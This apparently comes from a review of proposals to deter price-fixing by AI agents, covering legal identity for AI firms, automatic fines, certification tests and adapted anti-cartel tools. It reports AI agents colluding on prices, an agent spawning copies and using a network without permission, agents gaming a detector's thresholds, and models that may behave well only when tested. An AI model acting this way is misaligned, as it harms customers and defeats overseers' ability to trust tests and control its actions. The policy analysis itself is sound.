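A penalty works only if it reaches someone who can change what the agent does. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that starts 17 copies of itself and brings in other companies' agents to speed up a slow internet connection. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of the agents used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that authorised the connection.

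Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs to establish two kinds of identity for AI systems. "Thin identity" links each action to a human principal, and "thick identity" sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can reward or punish the unit itself. They think human liability alone is too weak because the principal may be dead, abroad or unable to pay, and often could not have predicted what the agent would do. They compare relying on human liability alone to a legal system that could punish Walmart for a murder by an employee but could not punish the employee.

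One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Each of its official acts carries a digital certificate that traces the act to the owners, which provides thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to develop through self-interest. AI systems need money and computing power to pursue their goals, so the AI managing an A-corp has an incentive to share control only with systems that have the same goals. An A-corp that chooses badly will lose its assets and fail. Those that survive should pursue consistent goals and avoid conduct that could make them liable for damages.

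This would make it easier to collect a fine from A, but cartels pose two problems. First, an A-corp has legally done nothing unless it uses its certificate, but cartels have never relied on courts to enforce their agreements. A could let an uncertified helper negotiate the $3 price and use its certificate only to sell lemonade, so the law would have to hold A responsible for the helper too. Second, liability discourages only what the law forbids, so an A-corp that feared damages might stop emailing its rivals but keep matching their prices.

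A cartel also requires more than one independent actor, so agents must be counted correctly to tell whether one is possible. If A, B and C belong to a single A-corp, they are probably not independent actors and cannot conspire with one another under Section 1. Customers would then need protection from a monopoly rather than a cartel.

Delaware, where many American companies register, is considering a simpler version. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, describe an "artificial intelligence company" (AIC) whose daily business an AI agent would manage. Like an A-corp, an AIC could own property and be sued. Its single member, a person or an entity, would have to give it enough capital, and the AIC would have to keep a log of its activities. The member would be liable for the AIC's debts only if they failed to fund it properly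 or used it for fraud or a wilful violation of law.

AICs would operate only inside a supervised trial that ends after 30 months. A committee would decide which ones to admit, and officials could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it. Each AIC would have to tell the businesses it deals with that it is a test entity and explain how to complain. AICs could not engage in banking. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that autonomous businesses will otherwise move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. They are not neutral, since Nay runs the company leading the project and Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State who would sit on the committee.

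The log would help cartel investigators, but the limit on liability could weaken deterrence. Suppose A becomes an AIC with $5,000 in capital, pays out its profits every day and joins a $3 cartel without the student's knowledge. After 63 days at $80 a day, the student will have received more than the $5,000 the company can lose. A capital requirement that rose with sales would reduce this problem. The member can also be an entity, so a long-lived trust could own an AIC.

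Either kind of company would help honest cooperation, because partners would know whom to sue if a stall took the ice and never returned the favour. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki disagrees and has argued that algorithms should be banned from running businesses because such firms would be useful mainly for crime.

### Automatic fines

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a way to build enforcement into the market itself. Their "governance graph" is a public list of the states a firm can be in and the events that move it from one to another. An active firm can receive a warning, then a fine, then a suspension. After each round, one program looks for signs of collusion and another applies only the penalties that the graph allows. Firms see their status before their next decision, and can return to good standing by waiting or by earning credits for competing.

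The test used Ryan Lin and his co-authors' quantity-setting game, with two firms and two products. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran it 90 times under each of three rules, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in different pairings. They scored collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the firms specialised and how concentrated the market for each product became, compared with ordinary competition.

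| Rule | Average score | Runs with strong or severe collusion | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written ban in the prompt | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Governance graph | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The graph lowered the average score in all six pairings. The written ban had mixed results, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms scored worse with it than without it. Firms received at least one penalty in 81 of the 90 runs, so the threat of penalties was rarely enough by itself. They received 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total.

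These results probably overstate the benefit to customers. The detector flagged concentration and specialisation, the same features that determined the score, so a firm could improve its score by learning to stay below the thresholds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Total profits fell by 16%, but fines made up some of that drop, and the paper does not report how much buyers saved.

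They also give a condition for deterrence:

p × S ≥ extra profit from colluding

Here p is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, and S is the expected size of the penalty. Suppose A and B are the only stalls and choose quantities, as the firms in the experiment did. Each earns $107 a day by competing and $120 by colluding, a gain of $13. The lowest fine in the experiment was 35% of a round's profit, or $42 here, which would deter collusion if p were at least 32%. If the two stalls compete on price instead, they earn nothing unless they collude, so their gain from colluding is the full $120. Even the highest fine, 100% of profit, would deter them only if a penalty were certain.

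The experiment therefore tested fines where they are most likely to work. Riemer and colleagues found a much weaker effect when a language model acting as a "warden" fined agents that competed on price. The warden's fines were also small, usually a few percent of profits. A five-day suspension would cost a colluding stall $600, so a 20% chance of one would be enough to deter collusion. But while stall A was suspended, stall B would be the only one on the street and could charge $3.

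A governance graph would not penalise firms for sharing a van, because its detector measures only how much firms sell. It could still penalise innocent behaviour. It treats several firms changing their output in the same direction at once as a warning sign, but lemonade stalls would do this on any hot day. Firms also cannot get relief from penalties while a product's sales are too concentrated, which with two sellers means that one has more than about 77% of sales. In the original market, one firm's unit cost for a product was 40 and the other's was 50, and competition without collusion would give the lower-cost firm about 64% of sales. If the second firm's cost were 60, the lower-cost firm would win 80% without colluding and would not qualify for relief.

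### Testing agents before they set prices

Riemer and colleagues want agents to pass a behavioural test before they make market decisions. They propose principles for certification, not a finished test. Examiners would keep the tests off the public internet and change them often. They would judge an agent by its prices and profits, not by its stated intentions, and would test it against copies of itself and against rivals known to collude or compete. A certificate would cover one prompt template, and any extra instructions or further training would void it.

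Low profits alone would not be enough to pass. An agent that charged $5 for lemonade would sell nothing and earn no more than one that charged $1. When Riemer and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 agents to avoid collusion, the agents' profits fell, but their average price rose. Newer models may respond better, as GPT-5.4 did in the same study.

An agent might also behave well only while it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits only during tests. This is a real risk, because the models in Vending-Bench often recognised that they were in a simulation. Riemer and colleagues suggest examining a model's internal activity for signs that it suspects a test, because these signs may not appear in its written reasoning.

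Certification would allow most harmless cooperation because it measures only pricing. The fixed prompt would restrict cooperation more, since A would lose its certificate if the student added "ask C for ice when the cooler breaks". The cost of testing could also keep out newcomers, whose arrival is one of the best defences against a cartel. If a certificate cost $5,000, D would need 84 days to earn it back at $60 a day. A cheaper test for small sellers and a list of permitted instructions about deliveries and repairs would help.

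### Borrowing from human anti-cartel tools

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, ask which of the authorities' tools against human cartels would work on agents. They offer proposals and report no new experiments.

An operator could punish a colluding agent by lowering its reward, taking away its communication tools or excluding it from the market. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation in which Q-learning platforms were penalized for pricing above the market average, and collusion almost disappeared when the penalty was large. On a real street, such a penalty would also punish a stall that charged more because its lemonade was better. If the average covered only the three stalls, they could form a cartel, all charge $3 and avoid the penalty. Exclusion can fail because a developer can change a model slightly and send it back under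 a new name. Harsh penalties may also make agents so cautious that they stop sharing vans.

Leniency encourages cartel members to report one another by rewarding the first to confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel. The CMA now offers leniency to firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. But agents that have only learned to match prices may have nothing to confess.

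A 2023 proposal by Banerjee, which Idowu and colleagues describe, does not require a confession. An authority promises to top up the revenue of the first seller to undercut a cartel if the others retaliate by cutting their prices. With a daily δ of 0.98, charging $3 for ever is worth $4,000 to A, while undercutting is worth only $239 if B and C respond by charging $1 for ever. A would prefer to undercut only if the authority guaranteed it $80 a day for at least about 160 days. In theory the authority never pays, because every stall expects the others to defect and the cartel collapses at once.

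In practice, the authority would struggle to tell retaliation from competition. If A found cheaper lemons and cut its price, B and C might match it only to keep their customers, and the authority would owe A money for an ordinary price war. Sellers could also take turns colluding and reporting to collect rewards. The rewards would also tempt agents to denounce a rival's mutual-aid pool as a cartel. GPT-5.6 Sol has already done something similar, breaking a price agreement and then demanding that Opus 5 be punished.

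Agents are easier to monitor than managers because their operators can record every message, price and tool call. Idowu and colleagues suggest automatic screening, followed by audits of suspicious cases and some random ones. But if cartels were rare, even a fairly accurate screen would flag many innocent groups. Suppose 50 of 1,000 groups of agents are fixing prices, and the screen catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 45 cartels and 95 innocent groups. Punishing every flagged group would hurt cooperation more than collusion, so operators should audit flagged groups first.

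Market design is meant to make collusion difficult, for example through sealed bids for bulk orders. A platform could also delay or combine the data that sellers see about one another. The platform would struggle to enforce this in a shop, because customers have to see prices and A can send a shopping agent to B's stall to check them.

Idowu and colleagues also suggest giving agents temporary names, so that cartel members cannot recognise and punish a traitor. This would undermine their own proposals for sanctions, which need stable identities. It would also seriously damage harmless cooperation, since B could not tell whether the stall asking for ice had refused to help last week.

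New competitors do much less harm to honest partners. When Free Mobile became France's fourth mobile operator in 2012, the three established companies, which had avoided offering low-cost options, responded with cheap brands. Authorities can also restrict specific kinds of information. In 2016 the European Commission got container shipping companies to stop publishing non-binding announcements of future price increases, which could have helped them coordinate. A similar rule would stop A from announcing plans to charge $3 next week, but A could still post today's price and ask B for ice.
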